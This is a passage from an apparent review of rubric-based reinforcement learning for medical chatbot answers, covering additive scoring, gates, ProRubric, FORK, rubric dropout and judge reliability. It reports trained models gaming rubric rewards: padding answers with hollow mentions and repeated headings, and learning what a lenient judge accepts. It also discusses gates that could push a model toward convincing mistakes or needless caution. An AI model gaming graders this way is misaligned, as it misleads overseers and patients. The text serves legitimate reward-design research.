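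Some HealthBench criteria encourage padding. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, describes a case in which a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks about screening. Two criteria, worth 7 points each, rewarded listing checks for other conditions, including hearing and vision tests, and giving general lifestyle advice. Four others in the same rubric penalised straying from the question.

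A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria, but the extra length raises its score only when it covers more of them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that two models scored higher when told to write in detail than when told to be concise, and their detailed answers were three to four times as long. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question also tended to score higher. But one group of answer sheets was 2.3 times as long as another and had almost the same average score (0.868 versus 0.875).

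OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, deducts about 3 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026). Such deductions can change how models rank. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applied a steeper deduction to a difficult part of the original HealthBench. The report's own model, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, fell behind two commercial models it had beaten before the deduction.

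Doctors don't write answers that meet every item on a list. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, asked physicians to answer 285 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria. Other physicians marked the answers, which met about 10 criteria on average. Eleven leading models met between 12 and 16, although GPT-5.1 marked their answers and they faced the full set of cases. The models may have given better answers, but a doctor who replies briefly and correctly will also miss most of a 30-item list. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement that its models outperform doctors on HealthBench.

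### Why errors are harder to list

A pharmacist could list the main points of a good answer about warfarin in a minute, but listing the possible mistakes would take much longer. An answer could say that food removes the risk, give the wrong dose of the substitute, tell the man to skip his warfarin for the weekend, or cite a study that doesn't exist. A criterion that catches one of these mistakes would miss the others.

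Writing criteria from a reference answer makes the imbalance worse, because a good reference answer shows what to include but contains no mistakes to warn against. One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its only "pitfall" is failing to mention the risk of correcting the acidity too quickly, which a response avoids by including one more thing. When the researchers removed all the pitfalls from a set of rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models write poor pitfalls because writing good ones requires predicting how a model will fail. HealthBench may also be a poor test of the pitfalls' value, since most of its weight goes to criteria that reward including something.

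In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors rubrics miss. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert a single medical error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of thirteen kinds, including wrong doses, invented evidence and missed drug interactions. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample. In 80.3% of their verdicts, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

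On all three medical benchmarks, the original and the damaged answer most often got identical scores. On HealthBench, the original won 59.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A rubric that could not detect the errors would get 50%. The result was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question. In one illustration, an answer that recommended a hundred times the right dose got a score indistinguishable from the safe answer's.

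Rubrics were better at catching errors their writers could anticipate, such as telling a patient to wait when the symptoms are urgent. They did worst on some of the errors reviewers agreed were serious, including wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds. The original answers may already have contained errors, and the inserted errors may differ from those models make naturally.

Some rubrics include a catch-all criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", but the judge then has to find errors unaided, which the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary. Farrow and colleagues found that general criteria shared across questions separated the two versions less well (a 54% win rate) than criteria specific to the question (61%). Including specific facts in a rubric does protect accuracy, but only for those facts.

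Gaps may be common even in rubrics written by experts. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models inspect HealthBench Professional. For 89.1% of its conversations, a majority of the models found that the rubric lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied. The models disagreed widely about many other faults, and no physicians checked their verdicts, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

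### Completeness and persuasion

Farrow and colleagues' experiment shows that rubrics miss errors, but it involves no training. Mahmoud and colleagues did train models, but their evidence about the cause is correlational. Nobody has trained the same model on two sets of rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to avoiding errors. The smaller decline on HealthBench fits the explanation, since its rubrics penalise more, but the model was only tested on those rubrics, not trained on them. Each setting also had just one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the results.

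The panel and the judges without rubrics were language models too. On a separate set of answers, the panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human experts usually agree with one another. That supports using them to mark criteria, but the comparison didn't test their overall preference for the shorter answers. They may rate long answers lower than patients would, or miss the same problems as the training judges.

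In the experiment, the reward rose when an answer covered more points and seldom fell when it got other points wrong, so the model wrote answers that appeared thorough but contained more false claims. This is persuasive error only if the apparent thoroughness also makes people more likely to believe those claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure that, since no person read the answers and decided whether to accept them. The judges without a rubric weren't misled, since they gave the longer answers lower marks for factual correctness.

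Lay readers may react differently. PRISM participants tended to find longer answers more factual, and the people in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted most of the low-accuracy medical answers they saw. But Hosking and colleagues' raters stopped rewarding length once answers became repetitive, so a reader might stop reading a 5,800-character answer about a sore knee before reaching the mistake.

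## Scoring rules that stop manner from making up for error

A rubric that adds up points lets an answer lose marks for a mistake and earn them back elsewhere. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler with a fever, and the rubric gives 4 points for the correct dose, 1 for a warm tone, 1 for a clear layout, 2 for reassurance and 2 for advice about when to see a doctor. An answer that gets the dose wrong but earns every other point scores 6, while an answer that gives only the correct dose scores 4, so training would favour the answer with the mistake.

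The obvious remedy is to give the dose more weight. If the dose is worth w points and the other criteria still total 6, the plain correct answer scores w and the polished wrong one scores 6, so the correct answer ranks higher once w exceeds 6. This threshold rises as the rubric gets longer. With 25 optional criteria worth 1 point each, the dose would need more than 25 points.

Even a very heavy weight on the dose helps only if the model sometimes gets the dose right. Suppose it answers eight times, gives the wrong dose every time, and scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on the other criteria. GRPO, the algorithm used in much rubric training, subtracts the group's average of 3 from each score and divides by the standard deviation of about 1.87. The most polished wrong answer gets +1.6 and becomes more likely, while the plainest gets −1.6 and becomes less likely. The dose's weight has no effect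 because no answer earned it. Giving the other criteria very small weights doesn't help either, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the small differences back up.

A gate is a condition that must hold before any other points count. If giving the correct dose is a gate, a wrong answer scores 0 however polished it is, a plain correct answer scores 4, and a polished correct answer scores 10. The table compares the two rules for the eight wrong answers, and for the same group after a plain correct answer replaces one that scored 3. A positive number means training makes that answer more likely.

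| Group of eight answers | Scoring rule | Most polished wrong answer | Plain correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Additive | +1.60 | (none) |
| All wrong | Gate | 0 | (none) |
| One correct | Additive | +1.51 | +0.46 |
| One correct | Gate | −0.38 | +2.65 |

When a scoring rule adds points for manner to points for accuracy, the model learns to present its wrong answers better, even if one of its eight answers to a question is correct. A gated rule, which gives points for manner only to correct answers, ranks the correct answer highest. But if all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

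### Criteria that count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an attempt to build gates into medical rubrics. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with ordinary additive scoring and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness was its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, which concern whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

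Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 steps. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not get lost in a long text.

The researchers blame the fixed number of points assigned to each criterion. A correct decision about urgency may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which any model can add. They tested this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

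| Edit to the answer | Additive scoring | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, deleting the most important advice changed the reward about as much as rewording the answer did. Naming an extra item more than made up for the deletion.

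ProRubric is the researchers' alternative. A language model sorts each checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph. A group earns its points only if everything in it holds:

score = total weight of the groups that hold / total weight of all groups

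A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, and a model earns it only by meeting every criterion in the group. In a group of three, if a model meets each of two criteria half the time, independently, then meeting the third earns the group's weight only a quarter of the time. If it nearly always meets the other two, meeting the third nearly always earns the full weight.

Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. These clauses cover faults that are missing from the original criteria. A model can't offset a failure clause by adding more material, as it can with a deduction.

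ProRubric reduces compensation but doesn't eliminate it, because it still adds up points across groups. In the paracetamol illustration, suppose one group contains the dose and the closing advice, worth 6 points together, and another contains the tone, layout and reassurance, worth 4. The polished wrong answer now scores 4 instead of 6. But the plain correct answer falls from 4 to 0 because it lacks the closing advice. An answer with the correct dose and the advice scores 6, more than either of the others. The outcome depends on how the criteria are grouped, and a strict rule can punish a correct answer for a minor omission.

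The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, both higher than under additive scoring. A larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 under additive scoring. Both models still scored lower than before training, when the smaller one scored 54.1 and the larger one 62.5.

The addition that remains in the scoring probably explains much of this, because extra material can still complete another group. The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. The researchers also point out that the untrained model earned its high appropriateness with conservative answers that left out most of what the rubrics covered.

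### Length, weights and the choice of judge

Additive training changed several things at once, so the researchers varied them separately. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
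| Additive, with important criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. At about 6,800 characters, they were also much shorter than ProRubric's, yet scored about ten points lower. Length alone therefore can't explain the fall, but it may contribute, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

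The reweighting is directly relevant to the paracetamol example. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness did not change. Tripling may have been too little, since the many easier criteria could together still outweigh each critical one.

Under additive scoring, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but it also prevented most of the learning, so coverage rose only to 28.4. ProRubric with a milder penalty gave a better compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5. Additive scoring with the same mild penalty reached only 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

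The choice of judge affects the size of the fall more than its direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, so a harsh judge can't explain why one rose while the other fell. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company's model family, ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order. With a judge related to the one used in training, the score still fell, but by 8 points instead of 28.

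That related judge was more lenient towards the model after training. It accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training and on about 45% after additive training. The model may have learned to write answers that this family of judges is more likely to accept.

Both main judges also compared whole answers without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model to the additively trained one in 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and the other did so in 94%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the ProRubric-trained model's answers to the untrained model's, but GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's. It is therefore unclear whether ProRubric improved the model or only harmed it less than additive training did.

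Strict gates don't seem essential to the gain. A judge that read the original checklist and gave one overall mark did as well as ProRubric, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of an overall mark with a fixed sum. A version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group also did about as well as the all-or-nothing version. In all three methods, a criterion no longer earns points on its own.

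The rubrics could still pick out good answers. When the researchers trained the model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the highest-scoring of six, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about level with ProRubric's. Imitation also lowered scores on separate medical and science exams by more than five points each. But because appropriateness rose when the same kind of rubric was used only to choose examples, the result suggests that the harm came from training a model to maximise the sum.

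### Why writing and dialogue fared better

Additive scoring reduced appropriateness more in some subjects than in others. For this comparison, the researchers used four general criteria: whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Change under additive scoring | Change under ProRubric |
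|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Much of the difference may come from how much each rubric rewards brief mentions. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned 32% as much as adding real material that nobody had requested. In dialogue it earned 13% as much, and in writing it produced no detectable gain. A model trained on the medical rubrics could therefore raise its score by adding many brief mentions, which would have earned little elsewhere.

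In dialogue, most of the decline came from added or repeated material. Both judges still preferred the trained model's answers overall, so users might accept a wordier answer if it also did more of what they wanted.

The Science rubrics show a problem besides hollow mentions. Their criteria often require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. But the rubrics still rewarded extra material that was correct and relevant, and the trained model's answers became more complete and less focused.

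The researchers leave open why writing improved. Extra material earned nearly as much credit there as in medicine, so their explanation seems to predict a decline. They suggest a writing model may work new material into the piece instead of adding it at the end. The untrained model also had more room to improve in writing, where it scored 38.9, compared with 50.0 in medicine. The four subjects differ in both task and rubric, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

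### Giving every sentence a mark

An answer can fail a group of criteria only for faults that someone has written down. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge examine everything in the answer. Its method, FORK, combines the ordinary coverage score with precision, the share of an answer's statements that are both correct and needed.

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings. The judge marks each unit as factually correct or incorrect, and a single error makes the whole unit incorrect.

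To decide which sentences are needed, the judge identifies those that help to meet each criterion. Every criterion has one unit of credit, which these sentences share equally. If three sentences all warn about bleeding, each gets a third. A sentence that helps to meet several criteria collects credit from all of them. The judge then sets a minimum for that answer, and any sentence below it counts as unnecessary. The score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

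score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The harmonic mean of coverage and precision is low if either one is low. An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

Suppose the polished wrong answer in the paracetamol illustration has eight sentences, of which one gives the wrong dose, two give reassurance and closing advice, and five are padding. Its coverage is 0.6 and its precision is 2/8, so it scores about 0.35. The plain correct answer has one sentence, with coverage of 0.4 and precision of 1, so it scores about 0.57. The correct answer now scores higher, although the rubric's weights haven't changed.

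The correct answer would lose again if the polished wrong answer dropped its padding. With three sentences, two of them correct and needed, its precision rises to 2/3 and its score to about 0.63. FORK counts a dangerous dose as one bad sentence, no worse than a harmless slip. It discourages padding and frequent mistakes, but a short answer with one fatal mistake can still score well. A gate on the dose would catch that mistake, but only if the rubric included the dose.

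### How FORK compared with simpler remedies

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions, the same model and collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubrics. The win rate is how often the trained model won these comparisons.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate, RubricHub medical | Win rate, HealthBench | Average length in characters |
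|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | (not applicable) | (not applicable) | 2,432 |
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria on accuracy and need | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with more weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
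| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

The paper's abstract gives FORK's improvement as a rise from 10.6% to 68.0% on the RubricHub questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The starting figures are for OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training and was the best of the coverage-based alternatives. Ordinary coverage did worse than OnlineRubrics, so FORK's gain over it is larger.

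The two simpler remedies did little. One added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every claim to be correct and every part of the answer to be needed. A long answer will usually break such a rule somewhere. An answer with one error then fails just as an answer with ten does, so the model has no reason to reduce ten errors to one. Even an answer that meets both criteria gains only the points for those two.

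The other remedy increased the weight of the few criteria about avoiding faults. Precision ended slightly lower than under ordinary coverage.

When the judge decided whether each sentence was correct and needed, without sharing out credit, the win rate on the RubricHub questions was 44.0%. The general criteria used the same two ideas but did not ask about each sentence, and their win rate was 4.3%. When an ordinary average of precision and coverage replaced the harmonic mean, precision reached 55.3% but coverage fell to 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content by writing little that was wrong.

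*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a more favourable result for a general criterion, which required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under additive scoring and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The criterion had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, which may be why it had more effect. It also closely resembled the physicians' criteria used in the test, so the paper doesn't count it as part of its method.

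FORK's high win rates don't mean that training made its model more accurate. GPT-5.4 also rated several qualities from 1 to 7, and its average rating for factual correctness was 4.90 before training, 3.77 after training on ordinary coverage and 4.81 after training with FORK. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 with FORK. The method seems to have added useful content while avoiding most of the accuracy loss that came with ordinary coverage.

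Its advantage over ordinary coverage was largest in conciseness, where it was rated 4.49 and ordinary coverage 1.14. Some of the long answers were plainly broken. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained on ordinary coverage wrote a full answer, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started again, several times. Such a model is easy to beat, so the comparison with the untrained model is more informative.

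The win rates also depend on the judge's instructions. With instructions taken from another study, FORK and the simpler sentence-by-sentence variant were almost level on the RubricHub questions, at 84.8% and 84.6%. The results therefore support marking individual sentences more strongly than they support FORK's particular way of sharing credit. Because a language model made these comparisons, they don't show whether people would be less likely to believe the remaining mistakes.

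### When format should earn points

Engineers face a simpler version of the same trade-off when they train models on problems with checkable answers. They often give a small reward for putting the answer in the requested format, so that a model has something to learn before it can solve the problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that the model may learn only the format and produce boxed wrong answers. Verma's rule is to reward format only when the answer is correct.

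The same problem appeared on a larger scale in Verma's search agent, a model with 4 billion parameters that looks up information before answering. Its reward gave points for correct answers and for using the retrieved passages, and subtracted points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the agent behaved more like a careful researcher and its training reward rose to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

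Verma then put the other components behind a gate that opens gradually:

score = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other rewards and penalties)

F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The function σ is the curve used to fit reward models, 1 / (1 + e^−x). The other components count for 0% of their value when F1 is 0, about 31% when it is 0.5, and about 73% when it is 1. A partly correct answer therefore gets some reward, and improving it raises the reward.

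The agent got through training with a plain sum but did worse than with this gate. The evidence is rough, however. Verma's tests of the individual components are incomplete because one ran out of memory, another was paused and a third hadn't started. Two 500-question evaluations of the best agent also gave different results, about 31% and 23% correct. Verma considers the ranking of the versions better supported than the exact scores.

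In mathematics, by contrast, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PrAg-PO* that simple additive format rewards often worked best, while complicated conditions could reduce accuracy. They trained three small models with several styles of instruction, some of which required special tags around the reasoning and the final answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, and following the format earned up to 1 more, whether or not the answer was right.

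Without the format reward, one model's accuracy was consistently lower and its training broke down after about 1,500 steps. With the reward, the model kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. In another test, answers earned no format points if they continued for 70 characters or more after the final result. This rule was meant to stop the model from rambling, but it made training break down early.

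These results conflict with Verma's rule less than they seem to. Tags are easy to learn, and once every answer has them, they add the same amount to every score. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average, so which answers become more likely then depends on correctness. Tone, reassurance and extra advice have no such limit, since a model can nearly always add more.

The models that Lu and colleagues trained could solve some of the problems from the start, and a program checked the final answers reliably. Tags also don't make a wrong answer more convincing. The researchers compared additive format points with no format points. The restrictive rule they tried limited the text after the answer, which is different from rewarding format only when the answer is correct. This suggests that additive rewards are safe for simple requirements that a model masters quickly, provided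 something else checks correctness well.

### What a gate costs

A gate gives a model nothing to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong, which happens more often the less often the model succeeds. If the model gets the dose right 30% of the time, eight independent answers will all be wrong about 6% of the time. That rises to 43% if the model is right 10% of the time and 92% if it is right 1% of the time, so gates work worst on the questions where a model most needs to improve.

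ProRubric showed a milder form of this problem. When it merged all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers received identical rewards. Appropriateness stayed about the same, but coverage dropped from 35.0 to 33.5.

Verma suggests several ways to keep some training signal, including imitation training first, partial credit and easier early problems. Verma also keeps some components outside the gate. A penalty for an unsafe action should apply even when the task fails, because otherwise training would not discourage dangerous behaviour in a model that gets everything wrong.

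A gate's wording can also make a model too cautious or not cautious enough. If the rule is "contains no wrong dose", an answer that gives no dose passes and can still earn points for kindness and layout. The model may learn to send every parent to a pharmacist, even when it knows the dose. If the rule is "contains the correct dose", leaving the dose out and guessing wrongly both score zero, so guessing can only help the model's score.

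A developer can avoid both problems by scoring the three outcomes differently. For example, if a correct dose earns 4 points, no dose earns 0 and a wrong dose loses 12, a model that is right with probability p averages 4p − 12(1 − p) points when it answers. That average is above zero only if p is greater than 75%. The size of the penalty sets how sure the model should be before it gives a dose. A rule like this needs a judge that can distinguish a missing dose from a wrong one.

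The closest experimental evidence of over-caution comes from FORK's version with an ordinary average. Its precision was high, but its coverage ended only slightly above the untrained model's. The full method's coverage was also about three points below that of ordinary coverage training. Some of that loss may be acceptable in medicine, where a missing detail often does less harm than a false one.

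Finally, a gate increases how much the model gains by fooling the judge. In the paracetamol rubric, additive scoring gives the polished wrong answer 6 points if the judge spots the error and 10 if it doesn't. With a gate, the same answer gets 0 or 10, so the gain rises from 4 points to 10. A judge that often misses the error would then train the model to make convincing mistakes, as a hurried rater might.

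FORK depends heavily on such judgements because it needs a verdict on every sentence. Ryu and colleagues compared their training judge's decisions with the majority decision of three leading models on 40 medical answers from the untrained model. The correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness and only 0.53 for whether a sentence was needed. Judging may become harder during training, as the model learns which mistakes the judge misses.

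## Who grades, and what the grader can check

Requiring the correct dose does no good if the judge can't recognise a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose raters accept 80% of a model's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and a more confident tone raises both figures by 15 points. Being right then raises the model's approval by 10 points, while sounding sure raises it by 15. If better-informed raters accept only 20% of the wrong answers, being right raises approval by 60 points and the confident tone still adds only 15. The example shows why so many remedies focus on the grader.

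Developers can change raters' instructions, help raters check answers, keep altering the criteria a judge model applies, or correct the ratings statistically afterwards.

### Instructions to raters

The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's training answers put helpfulness above truthfulness, and Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order for the final evaluations. The reward model learned only from the training rankings, so putting truthfulness first in the evaluations could reveal a problem but could not teach the model to avoid it. The automatic scores on one test, TruthfulQA, also overstated the trained models' gains. The researchers thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, for pointing this out.

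Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from a company that recruits raters, gives a similar order, telling raters to rank answers by "helpfulness, accuracy, and harmlessness — in that order". It defines an accurate answer as one that contains correct information, doesn't mislead and includes all the relevant information. The last requirement is about completeness, so a rater who follows this definition could reasonably call a long answer with one mistake more accurate than a short answer with none. The guidelines also ask raters to explain any trade-offs they made, which at least gives a second person something to check.

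A developer could instead collect separate scores for accuracy and manner, and train mainly on the accuracy scores. But other flaws in an answer can still affect how raters judge its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers that were merely off-topic.

It might work better to have one rater check a list of the claims, without the greeting, layout or reassurance around them, and another judge the complete answer. FORK does something similar, using a judge model to mark each sentence. Hosking and colleagues didn't try this with people, so it is unclear how much of the halo effect it would remove.

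### Expertise, sources and time

Expertise helps, but MultiPref's experts favoured longer answers only slightly less than its other annotators did. Access to sources doesn't guarantee accurate grading either, because researching a wrong answer can make people more confident in it, as happened in the *Confirmation Bias* experiment. A rater needs the right passage, enough time to find it and a reason to look for evidence against the answer.

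Judge models are also less reliable on specialist material. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had people decide which criteria a set of answers met, for 500 general prompts and 500 expert ones in science and mathematics. They then measured how well several judge models reproduced those verdicts. The judges averaged 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop is modest, but it occurs on the prompts where a lay rater would also struggle.

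### Judges who hear both sides

In a debate, a model arguing for a wrong answer faces an opponent whose task is to expose the mistake to the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about the QuALITY stories. Two language models that could read the story argued for different answers over several rounds. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, couldn't read the story, but an automatic check showed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

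After a debate, human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%. Without the story or a debate, they were right 60% and 48% of the time. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer.

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model rated most convincing. The judges became more accurate. Greater skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent, probably because the story contains more evidence for that answer and each side can point out the other's misreadings.

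In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, nobody argued against the trained model, and nothing showed the evaluators which quotations it had invented. Persuasion seems much less dangerous when someone equally capable argues the other side and evaluators can check the evidence.

These conditions are hard to meet. Checking quotations works when a known text contains the answer, but many questions about medicine or conduct have no such text. In the experiment, one of the two answers was always correct, whereas two debaters discussing a drug might both be wrong. The judges also chose between two short options, which is much easier than assessing a long answer with thirty claims.

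Kenton and colleagues applied the idea in training, where a critic's objections kept a judge model's verdicts reliable for longer. No one has yet shown that training with a critic makes a model's remaining errors less convincing to people.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A judge model with a fixed checklist makes the same mistakes at every step of training, so the policy can learn to exploit them over time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by hiding a random part of each rubric at every step, always leaving at least three criteria. The judge scores all sixteen answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Tests use the full rubric.

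Hiding criteria makes some answers' leads less dependable, though it doesn't change which answers come out ahead on average. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points, one through a single 4-point criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears completely half the time and the second only one time in sixteen. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore earns a noisier reward than an answer that is better in several respects. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

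They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the models' answers to new questions, using new rubrics. The new medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, and the science questions came from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions.

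Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

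The table gives the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun.

| Model size (parameters) | Test | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
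| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On the science questions, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric hidden and 21.5 points with the full rubric. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what a good answer needs.

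The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run that hid half the rubric, it scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%, no better than the run with the full rubric. A three-point difference can evidently arise by chance, so only the larger science gains give much reason for confidence.

A rubric can also contain several versions of one requirement. In a RubricHub rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, three differently worded criteria cover the age after which the injury becomes rare. If each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight, so the same content usually still earns points. *Block Dropout* groups such criteria by the similarity of their wording and hides them together. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six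 reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the repeated medical run, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout did better.

Neither version gives the judge any new knowledge. If GPT-4o-mini can't tell that a dose is wrong, removing half the other criteria won't enable it to.

### Adding criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria to the rubric as the policy changes. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria.

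In one example, someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks under the original rubric, but comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that separates them.

The researchers also prove that the error in each training update, compared with an update based on a complete rubric, is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding missing criteria therefore lowers the maximum error. But the proof assumes that the judge applies the written criteria correctly, so it doesn't cover a judge that accepts false statements.

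Qwen2.5-7B was trained with human-written rubrics, with and without the added criteria. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model, and its length-controlled version adjusts for answer length. GPQA consists of difficult science questions with known answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
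| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

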